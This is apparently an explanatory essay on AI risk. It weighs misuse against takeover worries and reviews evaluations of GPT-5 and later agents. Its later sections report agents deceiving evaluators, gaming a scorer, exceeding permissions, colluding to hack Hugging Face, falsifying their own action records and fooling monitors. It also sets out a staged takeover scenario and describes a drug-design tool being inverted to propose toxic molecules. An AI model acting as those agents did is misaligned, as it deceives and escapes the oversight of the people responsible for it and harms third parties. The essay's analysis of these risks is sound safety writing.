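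|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon, no model | 10 | 1% | 1,000 deaths | 100 deaths |
| Weapon, model adds skill | 10 | 3% | 1,000 deaths | 300 deaths |
| Weapon, model adds attempts | 30 | 1% | 1,000 deaths | 300 deaths |
| Fraud, no model | 2,000 | 2% | $5,000 | $200,000 |
| Fraud, model adds attempts | 200,000 | 1% | $1,000 | $2 million |

Tripling the attackers' skill does as much damage on average as tripling their number. Either change raises the chance of at least one successful attack in a year from about 10% to about 26%. Roughly three years in four would still pass without one, so a quiet year or two after a model's release would be very weak evidence that the risk had not risen.

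The two cases would look different in testing, though. A typical uplift test gives one group of people the model and another group only the internet, then compares how far they get. Such a test could detect the extra skill, but it would show no effect in the third row, where there are more attackers but each is no more skilled than before.

A model might also increase both the number of attempts and the skill behind them. Few people have every skill that a serious attack requires, and Carlini points out that each extra recruit might go to the police. A model that supplies the missing skills improves the odds for people who would have tried anyway, and encourages attempts by others who would never have found accomplices. If attempts and skill both triple, expected deaths rise ninefold, to 900.

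Extra attempts matter far more in fraud. In spear phishing, a criminal researches a victim and writes a message that seems to come from someone the victim trusts, such as their boss. This can take hours or days, so it pays only when the victim has a lot to lose. A model makes it cheap enough to try on everyone. In the last row of the table, the model is less effective at fraud than the human it replaces and its victims are poorer, yet total losses rise tenfold. A developer would miss this increase by asking only whether the model could write a better scam than a person.

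AI would probably increase attempts at mass murder less than attempts at fraud, since far fewer people want to commit mass murder than want money. The most important thing to track is therefore probably attackers' skill for weapons, and the number of attempts for fraud and harassment.

Job loss involves no attacker, so the calculation is different. An employer compares a worker's wage with the price of the software plus the cost of its mistakes. Carlini gives the example of a bank that makes callers get through layers of recorded menus. The menus are worse than a person, but they are cheap and customers put up with them. A model can therefore replace workers who do the job better than it does.

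### People who share this worry and reject the other

Transformer also says general AI poses "unique and terrifying risks of its own". Marcus thinks it is reasonable to worry about later, more powerful machines, and calls today's models a dress rehearsal for them. But many people who worry about what companies and criminals will do with AI think the takeover worry is mistaken.

Among them are Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", a name for programs that string words together without understanding them. On 31 March 2023, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they rejected the pause letter's talk of powerful digital minds as hype and a dangerous distraction. In their view, the harms of AI come from the people and corporations that deploy it, and are already happening. They listed the exploitation of workers, the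 theft of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They argued that speaking as if the software were the agent lets its builders escape responsibility. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and answer for their products' output.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the takeover worry more systematically. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. Such technologies change the world slowly, because somebody has to turn a new method into a product and organisations then have to rearrange their work around it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the full economic effects to take decades.

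Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, apparently because the model had disappointed people. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange. They wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that anyone GPT-5 had persuaded might not have understood the thesis. They think the main obstacles lie outside the laboratory, so they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if the models improve very fast.

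Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can make a model that refuses to do harm. A phishing attack may involve reading public profiles, picking targets and writing a persuasive message, and none of these steps is malicious on its own. The model that writes the message lacks the information to distinguish marketing from theft. Carlini makes the same point about a user who asks for help finding a flaw in a program "so I can patch it". Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put the main defences at later stages of an attack, in email filters, secure browsers and checks on orders for biological materials. In the fraud example above, filters that stopped nine in ten of the messages that would otherwise succeed would bring losses back down to $200,000.

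Their argument works better for phishing than for weapons. Persuasive emails have many innocent uses, but detailed instructions for making a nerve agent have very few, so the public loses little when a model refuses to give them.

Slow adoption also doesn't protect against misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. A hospital may take years to adopt a new tool, but a criminal can start using it immediately. The risk depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. They are hopeful about this because software that finds security flaws far faster than any person has been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of it. But they admit that the early internet had a bad period in which 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline,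 and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. Their view of AI as a "normal" technology is therefore more reassuring about clerical jobs than about attacks on hospitals.

They call catastrophic misalignment, the core of the takeover worry, "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. They argue that nuclear war is different because its probability depends on future events that nobody can measure in advance. They also expect people to catch a badly behaved system early. A robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly would never get a more important job. If a system only pretends to behave well, they consider that an engineering problem,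 which developers can tackle partly with other AI.

### Replies from the takeover camp

The fullest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It argues that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may be slow to install a new prediction tool, but in one survey 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions.

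They also deny that "speculative" risks are a separate kind of risk. Forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too: on the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of one before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Unknown facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, could settle that question as well. The group says that great uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent, and compares Narayanan and Kapoor to people who dismissed Covid in early 2020 because nobody had yet proved that it would spread outside China.

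This is a good answer to anyone who would ignore the takeover worry until there is proof. Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite take that view, and they want governments to make reducing the uncertainty a major goal.

The disagreement about control is harder to settle. Filters, audits and limits on access are ordinary computer security tools, designed on the assumption that your own software isn't plotting against you. A spy agency can't assume this about its staff, so it has to care about their loyalty as well as their passwords. AI Futures Project thinks advanced AI will put everyone in the same position. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor's methods might work indefinitely if AI stayed fairly weak and showed little initiative. The two sides therefore disagree less about security than about how capable AI will become.

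In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a blogger who writes as oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be about right on jobs up to 2035, but argues that the most concrete catastrophic risk is an engineered pathogen. This risk requires only a model that makes the work easier, not an AI with a will of its own. The blogger adds that a risk's importance depends on its probability multiplied by its impact, so a small chance of an enormous disaster still deserves attention. Narayanan and Kapoor propose screening orders for the materials needed to make pathogens. Whether screening would be enough is a practical question, and someone can worry about it without taking any view on takeover.

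Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction looks shaky. According to the blogger, the Forecasting Research Institute found that language models had already overtaken the median public forecaster and trailed the best human forecasters by about 20%. The institute projected that the models would match the best forecasters by mid-2027. A tie would not refute the prediction, but it would come close. On persuasion, the blogger cites an experiment in which GPT-4 usually won debates against people when it had personal details about them. That doesn't refute the prediction, because changing your mind in a debate doesn't require you to act against your own interests.

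### Aaronson's four questions

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic limits on AI development, and Gebru and Bender declined to sign the pause letter. Other people who doubted the takeover story did sign it, which puzzled Scott Aaronson, who was spending the year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety. Aaronson, in *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be*, put four questions to the signatories:

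1. Would your reasons have applied to almost any new technology, including the printing press and radio?
2. Why six months, and not six weeks or six years?
3. How would you ever know that it was safe to start again?
4. Were you calling GPT a worthless toy until last week? If it is dangerous because it is stupid, shouldn't a smarter GPT-5 be safer?

Aaronson thought that people who feared takeover could answer all four questions. They could say that no earlier invention could have become to us what we are to orangutans, and that a six-month pause is far too short but better than nothing. They could add that developers may resume when they understand their systems well enough to explain mathematically why they will do nothing bad, and that GPT-4 is frightening because it is so impressive. Aaronson found these answers consistent but did not accept their premises. He saw too many gaps in the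 story that began with training GPT-5 and ended with everyone dead.

Aaronson's objection to the people worried about misuse and disruption was the reverse of his objection to those worried about takeover. He accepted many of their premises but didn't see how a pause followed. In a later post, *AI safety*, he wrote that their arguments would have justified halting aviation or the internet until a committee had approved its social effects. He added that nobody can study those effects before people start using the technology.

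A model can be both unreliable and dangerous. In a comment on the first post, Hans Holander compared chatbots to unreliable aeroplanes that airlines had put into mass service. A smarter model would not necessarily be safer, because people rely more on a tool as it improves. If GPT-5 made half as many mistakes per task as GPT-4 but people gave it ten times as many tasks, it would make five times as many mistakes. A smarter model would also be more useful to criminals.

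Nobody had a principled reason for making the pause six months long. Another commenter, Chris Leong, thought six months was short enough to be politically possible and long enough for a public debate. Mowshowitz, who feared takeover, valued the pause almost entirely as a precedent, because he thought laboratories that had stopped together once would find it easier to do so again. Someone who worried only about misuse could value the pause for the same reason.

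The question about the printing press is more difficult. Alexis Hunt, also writing in the comments, accepted that the rule should cover every technology, but only for harms that people can already name. Specific gaps in the law might justify a pause, but vague fear of the unknown would not. Hunt would have paused development for 18 months to give governments time to fill those gaps, and let it resume once they had. This also gives a definite answer to the third question. The letter, as reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), called only for confidence that grows with the size of a system's possible effects, and gave no way to measure it.

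A proposal in Aaronson's later post may be the best answer to his third question. He suggested that people agree in advance on "fire alarms", such as a chatbot helping a terrorist make a weapon or helping a hacker find flaws that the hacker then exploits, and on how to respond to each. If the trend across models suggested that GPT-5 would be able to do one of these things, there would be a clear case for delaying its release. Developers could also test for it beforehand. None of this requires people to believe in takeover, or a committee to weigh up the whole future of society. Agreeing on the response is essential, though. Two of Aaronson's own earlier alarms, a student cheating with a chatbot and a depressed person's suicide after talking to one, had already gone off by then, and he still did not support the pause.

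These answers make a better case for rules about releasing and using models than for a halt to training them. Hunt made the same point. If an engineer lets an AI approve a building's plans and the building collapses, the law should deal with the engineer who failed to check them.

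## Could a GPT-5-scale model seize power?

One way to check whether a particular model is the kind of system the takeover argument describes is to list the abilities a takeover would need and compare the model against the list. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, did this for GPT-4 and other language models of its time in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024). He took six abilities from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and added a seventh item, dangerous goals.

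| What a takeover may need | What Baum found in the models of the time |
|---|---|
| Raising its own intelligence | Models could write practice problems and learn from them, but human research drove progress |
| Strategy against intelligent opponents | Poor, even on simple planning tasks |
| Manipulating people | Some skill at deception, mixed with frequent nonsense |
| Hacking | Useful tools for human hackers, with little sign of operating alone |
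| Developing new technology | Some help to human scientists |
| Earning money or running an economy | Gains for some workers, while the developers made large losses |
| Dangerous goals | Unclear |

Baum writes the risk as R = P_T × P_K. P_T is the chance that a system is able to take over, which depends on the first six items, and P_K is the chance that a system able to take over would do so with catastrophic results. He doesn't estimate either one, because the abilities support one another in ways that nobody knows how to quantify. For instance, a system that can persuade someone to give it a password needs less skill at hacking.

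Baum considered strategy the most important ability, and the models were worst at it. When researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order, it produced "We need both to survive". Baum concluded that the chance of any current model being able to take over was low, perhaps very low. He didn't put it at zero, since a model might have abilities that nobody had found or that it was hiding. He doubted that later language models would be able to take over either, but he knew that experts were divided on this. He therefore advised governments to monitor the six abilities and to consider halting research if those abilities improved.

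His verdict is now history, because the models it describes are long out of date. The list is still useful for judging their successors.

### METR's three weeks with GPT-5

Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI let METR test it for three weeks. The results are in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on how the model was tested. GPT-5 combines a fast model for easy questions with a slower one that reasons at length before answering. METR tested the reasoning model, the stronger of the two.

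METR judged it unlikely that GPT-5 could make AI researchers more than ten times as productive, mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work, or replicate on its own and keep the copies running outside anyone's control. It expected these conclusions to hold after a further improvement about as large as the step from o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, to GPT-5.

None of the three is a takeover, but most takeover scenarios involve at least one of them. A model that can't keep a few copies of itself running without help is very unlikely to defeat a government, so the negative results are strong evidence that GPT-5 couldn't seize power. A positive result would have been much weaker evidence that it could, because replicating is far easier than taking power.

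METR relied partly on assurances from OpenAI, including that nobody had suppressed the model's abilities for the tests or trained it to hide its reasoning. METR's *June August 2025 Progress Report* (2025) says these assurances made the evaluators more confident that their measurements weren't misleading. METR conceded that a sufficiently capable model could have done badly on purpose, but thought that doing so undetected was probably well beyond GPT-5.

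Another weakness was that the tests came late. A developer's staff use a new model before its release, and a thief could steal it then, so if METR had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed.

### Two hours and fifteen minutes

METR's main measurement was GPT-5's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. To estimate this, METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the model's success rate against how long the tasks took people, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

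METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for o3. OpenAI had released o3 four months earlier, so the horizon grew by half in four months, a rate that would double it roughly every seven months. METR called the result consistent with the long-term trend. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes, which includes o3's figure.

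The number means that GPT-5 fails half of two-hour tasks, so no one could leave it alone with one and expect finished work. If a plan needed ten such tasks in a row and any failure ended it, the plan would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. An agent can often notice a mistake and try again, but a failed attempt to take power would alert its targets.

The tasks are also tidier than real work. In another METR project that summer, the code an AI agent wrote for real software projects often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a person's review. A time horizon in software also doesn't directly measure skill at persuasion, politics or handling an opponent. But the tests may also underestimate the model, because better scaffolding or further training might have brought out abilities that the testers missed.

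### Deception, and a model that suspects a test

A model with modest abilities could still have worrying tendencies, which bear on the second factor in Baum's formula. Apollo Research, which specialises in evaluating AI deception, tested GPT-5 in more than 4,600 runs across 26 evaluations designed to elicit covert behaviour. GPT-5 acted covertly in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3 and 28% for a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful. Much of the released model's good conduct therefore seems to have come from safety training, which another developer could leave out.

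One evaluation put the model under pressure to falsify a record. Given an ordinary goal, such as keeping an aircraft in service, it cheated 3.4% of the time. When the instructions described the goal as its only one and the sole measure of success, it cheated 20.7% of the time, often citing that wording as its justification. The model cheated to achieve a goal that a person gave it, which is different from having a secret goal of its own, but the result suggests that deception becomes more common as a goal gets more weight.

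Apollo also found that GPT-5 often reasoned about what the test was for and what the grader wanted, but did so less often in the runs where it acted covertly. The model may therefore have behaved better when it suspected a test, so the 4% may be too low. This is only a correlation, and GPT-5 sometimes acted covertly even after considering that it might be in a test.

OpenAI also ran an automatic monitor over GPT-5's written reasoning in a large sample of conversations resembling real use, which give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. The monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of answers, compared with 4.8% for o3. On a separate set of examples, about one in five flags was a false alarm, and the monitor missed about one in six real cases. Many of the cases were minor, such as leaving out sources that the instructions had asked for.

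A monitor of this kind can't detect plans that a model keeps out of its written reasoning. OpenAI added tests of this to the system card in April 2026. GPT-5's reasoning revealed more about its behaviour to a monitor than o3's did, and GPT-5 was poor at controlling its reasoning even when users asked it to. It would therefore have had difficulty hiding a long-running plan.

OpenAI had also tried to train the dishonesty away by giving GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't do them. GPT-5 was deceptive on 17% of impossible coding tasks, compared with 47% for o3. When researchers removed an image and asked about it anyway, GPT-5 answered deceptively 9% of the time and o3 87%. This was the sort of specific countermeasure that Cotra had said ordinary training lacked, and it substantially reduced deception but did not eliminate it.

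### Self-improvement and hacking

OpenAI ran its own tests of whether GPT-5 could do AI research. GPT-5 improved modestly on earlier models but stayed below the threshold at which company policy requires extra safeguards. Of the three areas the policy tracked, OpenAI applied such safeguards only in biology and chemistry, as a precaution. GPT-5 was the best of the tested models at reproducing published research and at repeating code changes that OpenAI's engineers had made. The hardest test used 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5 found the cause 2% of the time, the highest score.

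These tests measure work a model does alone, so they would miss a model that could finish nothing by itself but made every researcher much faster. METR's separate judgement about research speed is therefore important.

GPT-5 was also mediocre at hacking. Pattern Labs, a security company, gave it 36 challenges, and it solved 17 of the 18 easy ones, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that it would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. In OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5 couldn't complete any of the five attacks without hints.

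A model with this record couldn't have seized power in 2025. It was better than GPT-4 in most rows of Baum's table, but it wasn't reliable enough to carry out a long plan, and it couldn't break into well-defended systems or drive AI research. The abilities on the list have kept improving since then.

### Agents inside four companies

By early 2026 METR had shifted its focus from models at release to agents already working inside AI companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and described how staff used and monitored the models.

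METR assessed the possibility of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start one. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a serious effort to shut it down.

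The evidence on means shows rapid progress. If GPT-5's time horizon had kept doubling every seven months, models would not have reached tasks that take a person a month until about early 2029. Yet METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that agents were already completing some software projects that take experts days or weeks. These were the most favourable cases, where an agent can easily check whether it is making progress, so they aren't equivalent to a time horizon. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary, which are close to the weaknesses Baum had thought most important.

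METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. A takeover requires a goal that gives the agent a reason to keep power, and an agent that cheats to complete a task usually has no use for what it gained once the task is over.

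A model's opportunity to seize power depended on how well it was monitored. The most advanced models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so monitors could read it, and real monitoring systems had caught many instances of bad behaviour. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, which correspond to a model's written reasoning.

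The companies took part voluntarily, could withdraw without explanation, and could redact confidential details. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. If these conditions biased the results, they probably made the companies look safer than they were, which is a reason to be slightly more cautious about METR's reassurance than about its warning.

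METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

### Research without a researcher

Baum wrote that he would be much more worried if existing language models were doing most of the work of building better ones. OpenAI has since moved some way in that direction. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that OpenAI had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and decided which results to pursue. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

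OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, appeared on 18 November and gave figures for work that agents finish unaided. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* that agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

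METR and OpenAI measured different things, so this result doesn't show a lack of progress since GPT-5, which had managed half of its two-hour tasks more than a year before. METR used self-contained software tasks with automatic scoring, whereas OpenAI counted tasks its own researchers had given to agents. A benchmark horizon therefore shouldn't be treated as a measure of how long an agent can do someone's job. The change in OpenAI's own measure is more informative. If the researchers handed over similar tasks in March and October, the success rate on them doubled in seven months, and if the later tasks were harder, the agents improved by more than that.

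None of this amounts to an AI system running its own development. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, which is far below the tenfold speed-up METR looked for in GPT-5. Faster research affects the takeover worry mainly by shortening the time people have to respond to other warning signs, and a large one came in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

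On 8 July, OpenAI began testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a descendant of GPT-5, and a stronger internal model that the company described as highly persistent. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. Over the next few days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know this was happening.

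Three outside researchers, including Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traced the trouble to tasks that the test's designers had accidentally made impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They soon found a general method of producing correct answers but expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed with the answers they already had.

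The agents' organisation was more impressive than their motive. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others divided these up and passed them on. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that had set up the message board handed its work to a successor with more resources when its own budget ran low. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only help others. The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their instructions. Yet of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some time before the attack began, over 90% soon took part.

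Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found that they had succeeded in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 records examined. All the falsification was small in scale, and in the cases the researchers saw, the agents meant to deceive the scorer rather than people. The researchers might have missed subtler falsification.

The incident weakens one doubt about the takeover argument, which is that a model's aims might be too unsteady for a long deception because different copies wouldn't share them. Hundreds of separate agents took up a common project, and it outlasted individual agents. The incident is also a real example of instrumental convergence, since the agents acquired credentials, computers and administrative access because these were useful for getting a better score on a test. Hadshar's 2023 review had found no public example of such power-seeking,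 but this incident is one by Carlsmith's broad definition of power.

But the agents were trying to pass a test. They made little effort to hide from people and left an enormous written record, and Hugging Face cut off their access. Many of their runs had already ended the day before, and the investigators could not establish why. The July incident gave strong evidence of hacking and some evidence of strategy, two of the abilities in Baum's table, but no evidence of an aim beyond the test.

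Perhaps the most worrying fact is that the agents in July went on for days before anyone stopped them, even though they were not trying very hard to be stealthy. METR had found in the spring that agents were bad at stealth.

### Is this halfway to takeover?

Cotra found the incident far more alarming than she had expected. In a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she compared it with the typical cheating of six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that its code would pass. She wrote that, relative to that starting point, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging the size of the jump, not giving takeover a 50% chance.

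Cotra fears a takeover that starts inside an AI company. Agents would first set up a hidden deployment and interfere with the systems meant to detect it. They would recruit newer and stronger models into their group as the company trained them. Staff, unaware of this, would hand more and more work to agents, until the group controlled the company and the development of its later models. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those models too. In late August, Cotra thought frontier agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months.

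The first step is the best supported, since METR had already judged a small version of it plausible. The rest depends on people continuing to give the agents computers and responsibility for a long time without finding out what the agents are doing, and a serious investigation at any point could stop them. Her scenario is still more plausible than it would have been in 2023, because agents have now worked together in large groups, and the company's staff would give them much of the power voluntarily.

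Mowshowitz reacted even more strongly in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). He wrote that the incident matched what people worried about takeover had predicted, in more ways at once than he had thought possible. He added that readers would have dismissed it as too obvious if somebody had posted it as fiction.

In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, the technology journalist Glyn Moody (2026) called "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures many important issues. He counted three major incidents in recent months in which agents had escaped containment. One was the Hugging Face attack. Another occurred during a British safety evaluation. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents powered by Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online. Some invented human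 identities to manipulate people. In the third, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board, and some made edits under a name that looked like its administrator's. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public.

Moody has a point about the word "rogue," which suggests rebellion. The Hugging Face agents were pursuing a high score, which is roughly what their training had rewarded. OpenAI's mistakes, including impossible tasks and weak isolation, were ordinary engineering failures that the company can fix. But Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on rebellion. It requires only that systems behave like planners with a goal, as these agents did. Better isolation would make a repeat less likely, but it wouldn't change what the agents do when they get the chance.

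The investigation also leaves a lot unsettled. OpenAI limited it mostly to one week in July, and agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that week. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and they couldn't run experiments on the main model involved. They also didn't examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or, most relevant to takeover, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

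### What would change people's minds

Evidence of this kind may change people's minds less than one would expect. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk and asked them to find out why (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The concerned group were experts in the field, while the sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

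The participants discussed their reasons at length, but neither group moved much towards the other. They also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, while the concerned group would be reassured if there were none. Yet the researchers expected one of the strongest cruxes to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point, averaged over the possible answers. A clear finding could move some people much further.

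The groups were much closer on a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. So part of their disagreement was about how soon AI could do serious harm. The sceptics were confident about this century because they expected change to be slower, and that expectation is harder to defend after the past year than it was in 2023.

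In 2025, METR judged GPT-5 unlikely to be able to replicate on its own. By March 2026, it thought that agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start a small unauthorised deployment, but not keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

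## Chemical weapons: what AI adds and what still stands in the way

The best-known evidence that AI could help someone make a chemical weapon comes from an experiment before GPT-4 that used a program much simpler than a chatbot.

### A drug search in reverse

In 2020 the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that looks for drugs against rare and infectious diseases, to speak about how people might misuse drug-discovery software. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, one of its scientists, tested this with their own program, MegaSyn. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, MegaSyn proposed about 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included a nerve agent, other known chemical weapons and many apparently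 new substances.

MegaSyn proposes molecules and scores them using machine-learning models that predict how each would behave in the body. A molecule normally gains points for acting on the intended target, such as a protein involved in a disease, and loses points for being toxic. In simplified form, the score is S = A − wT, where A is the predicted activity, T is the predicted toxicity and w is the weight given to toxicity. The program then proposes more molecules like the high scorers, so the search moves towards substances that work and do little harm. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that rewarded toxicity instead, in effect changing the score to S = A + wT.

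In an invented example with w set to 1, one molecule has an activity of 7 and a toxicity of 1, and another has an activity of 8 and a toxicity of 9. The drug search scores them 6 and −1 and selects the first. The reversed search scores them 8 and 17 and selects the second.

A company that wants to make safe drugs needs to predict which molecules are dangerous, and the same predictions can be used to find poisons. The overlap was unusually close in this case because Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had already used MegaSyn to look for Alzheimer's drugs that act on the same target in the body as the nerve agent. Urbina said the search for poisons "wasn't any different from something we had done before".

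MegaSyn was also a narrow system that only proposed and scored molecules. It couldn't hold a conversation, explain how to make the molecules or plan an attack, and its only objective was the score. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a system can be dangerous without being general, which is why the Future of Life Institute used it to defend the pause letter.

The researchers generated a list of designs, not chemical weapons as the institute wrote. MegaSyn predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than the nerve agent, but nobody knows how many of those predictions were right. Urbina and Ekins felt they might already have crossed an ethical line, so they didn't narrow the list down further, let alone make or test anything on it. Searching for extreme scores also tends to turn up cases where the prediction is wrong. But the program's designs included real chemical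 weapons, although nobody had given it the exact structure of the nerve agent, so its predictions clearly had some value.

### Design is seldom the obstacle

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may not be in practice. She thought it premature to regulate such software before anyone had shown that it made weapons easier to develop.

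Someone who wants to poison a crowd can use a known agent. Chemists discovered the first nerve agents in the 1930s, and several states later produced them in quantity. The attacker still has to obtain materials and equipment, make enough of the agent, survive handling it, put it in a form that can be released, and deliver it without being caught.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that bans these weapons. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by a working group of its scientific advisers, gives a similar account of the obstacles. Attackers have had trouble getting ingredients and specialised equipment, and have lacked tacit knowledge, which chemists pick up through practice and seldom write down. Examples include how to tell why a reaction has failed and what changes in a larger batch.

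How much AI helps an attacker depends on which stage it helps with. Suppose an attack has four stages after the choice of agent, each with an independent 50% chance of success. The whole attack then succeeds about 6% of the time. A perfect design tool would not change that figure, because the attacker already had a suitable design. An adviser who raised the chance of success at each of the four stages to 60% would more than double it, to 13%. These numbers are invented and real stages aren't independent, but MegaSyn, a design tool, helps with the stage where an attacker needs help least.

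The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the standard historical case. In March 1995 its members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people, and thousands sought treatment. An attack in the city of Matsumoto the year before had killed eight. The sect had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own plant, and it used an agent that had been known for over half a century. Yet the plant never produced the quantities the leaders wanted, and accidents there injured the sect's own members. The chemists made the Tokyo batch in a hurry because the leaders expected a police raid. The sect could have killed many more people if the product had been purer and the method of release less crude.

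Both sides of the argument can cite Aum. The case shows that even a rich, patient group with qualified staff may fail at most of what it attempts. But it also shows that such a group can kill people with a poor product, and that Aum's worst problems were practical ones that a knowledgeable adviser might have helped solve.

New agents would matter more to a state, or to a very capable group that wanted to avoid detection. The OPCW's advisers note that thousands of relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls. Detectors usually compare a sample with a library of known substances, so they have more trouble with new ones. The advisers want the OPCW to use the same kind of design software to find such substances before an attacker does. Narrow design tools pose a real danger here, but mostly in the hands of attackers who can already handle the later stages.

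### Could a language model help with the rest?

The practical objection applies much more strongly to MegaSyn than to a chatbot. MegaSyn can only propose a molecule, whereas a language model can explain a procedure at the reader's level, suggest why an experiment went wrong and answer follow-up questions. This can partly substitute for the experienced colleague a lone attacker lacks.

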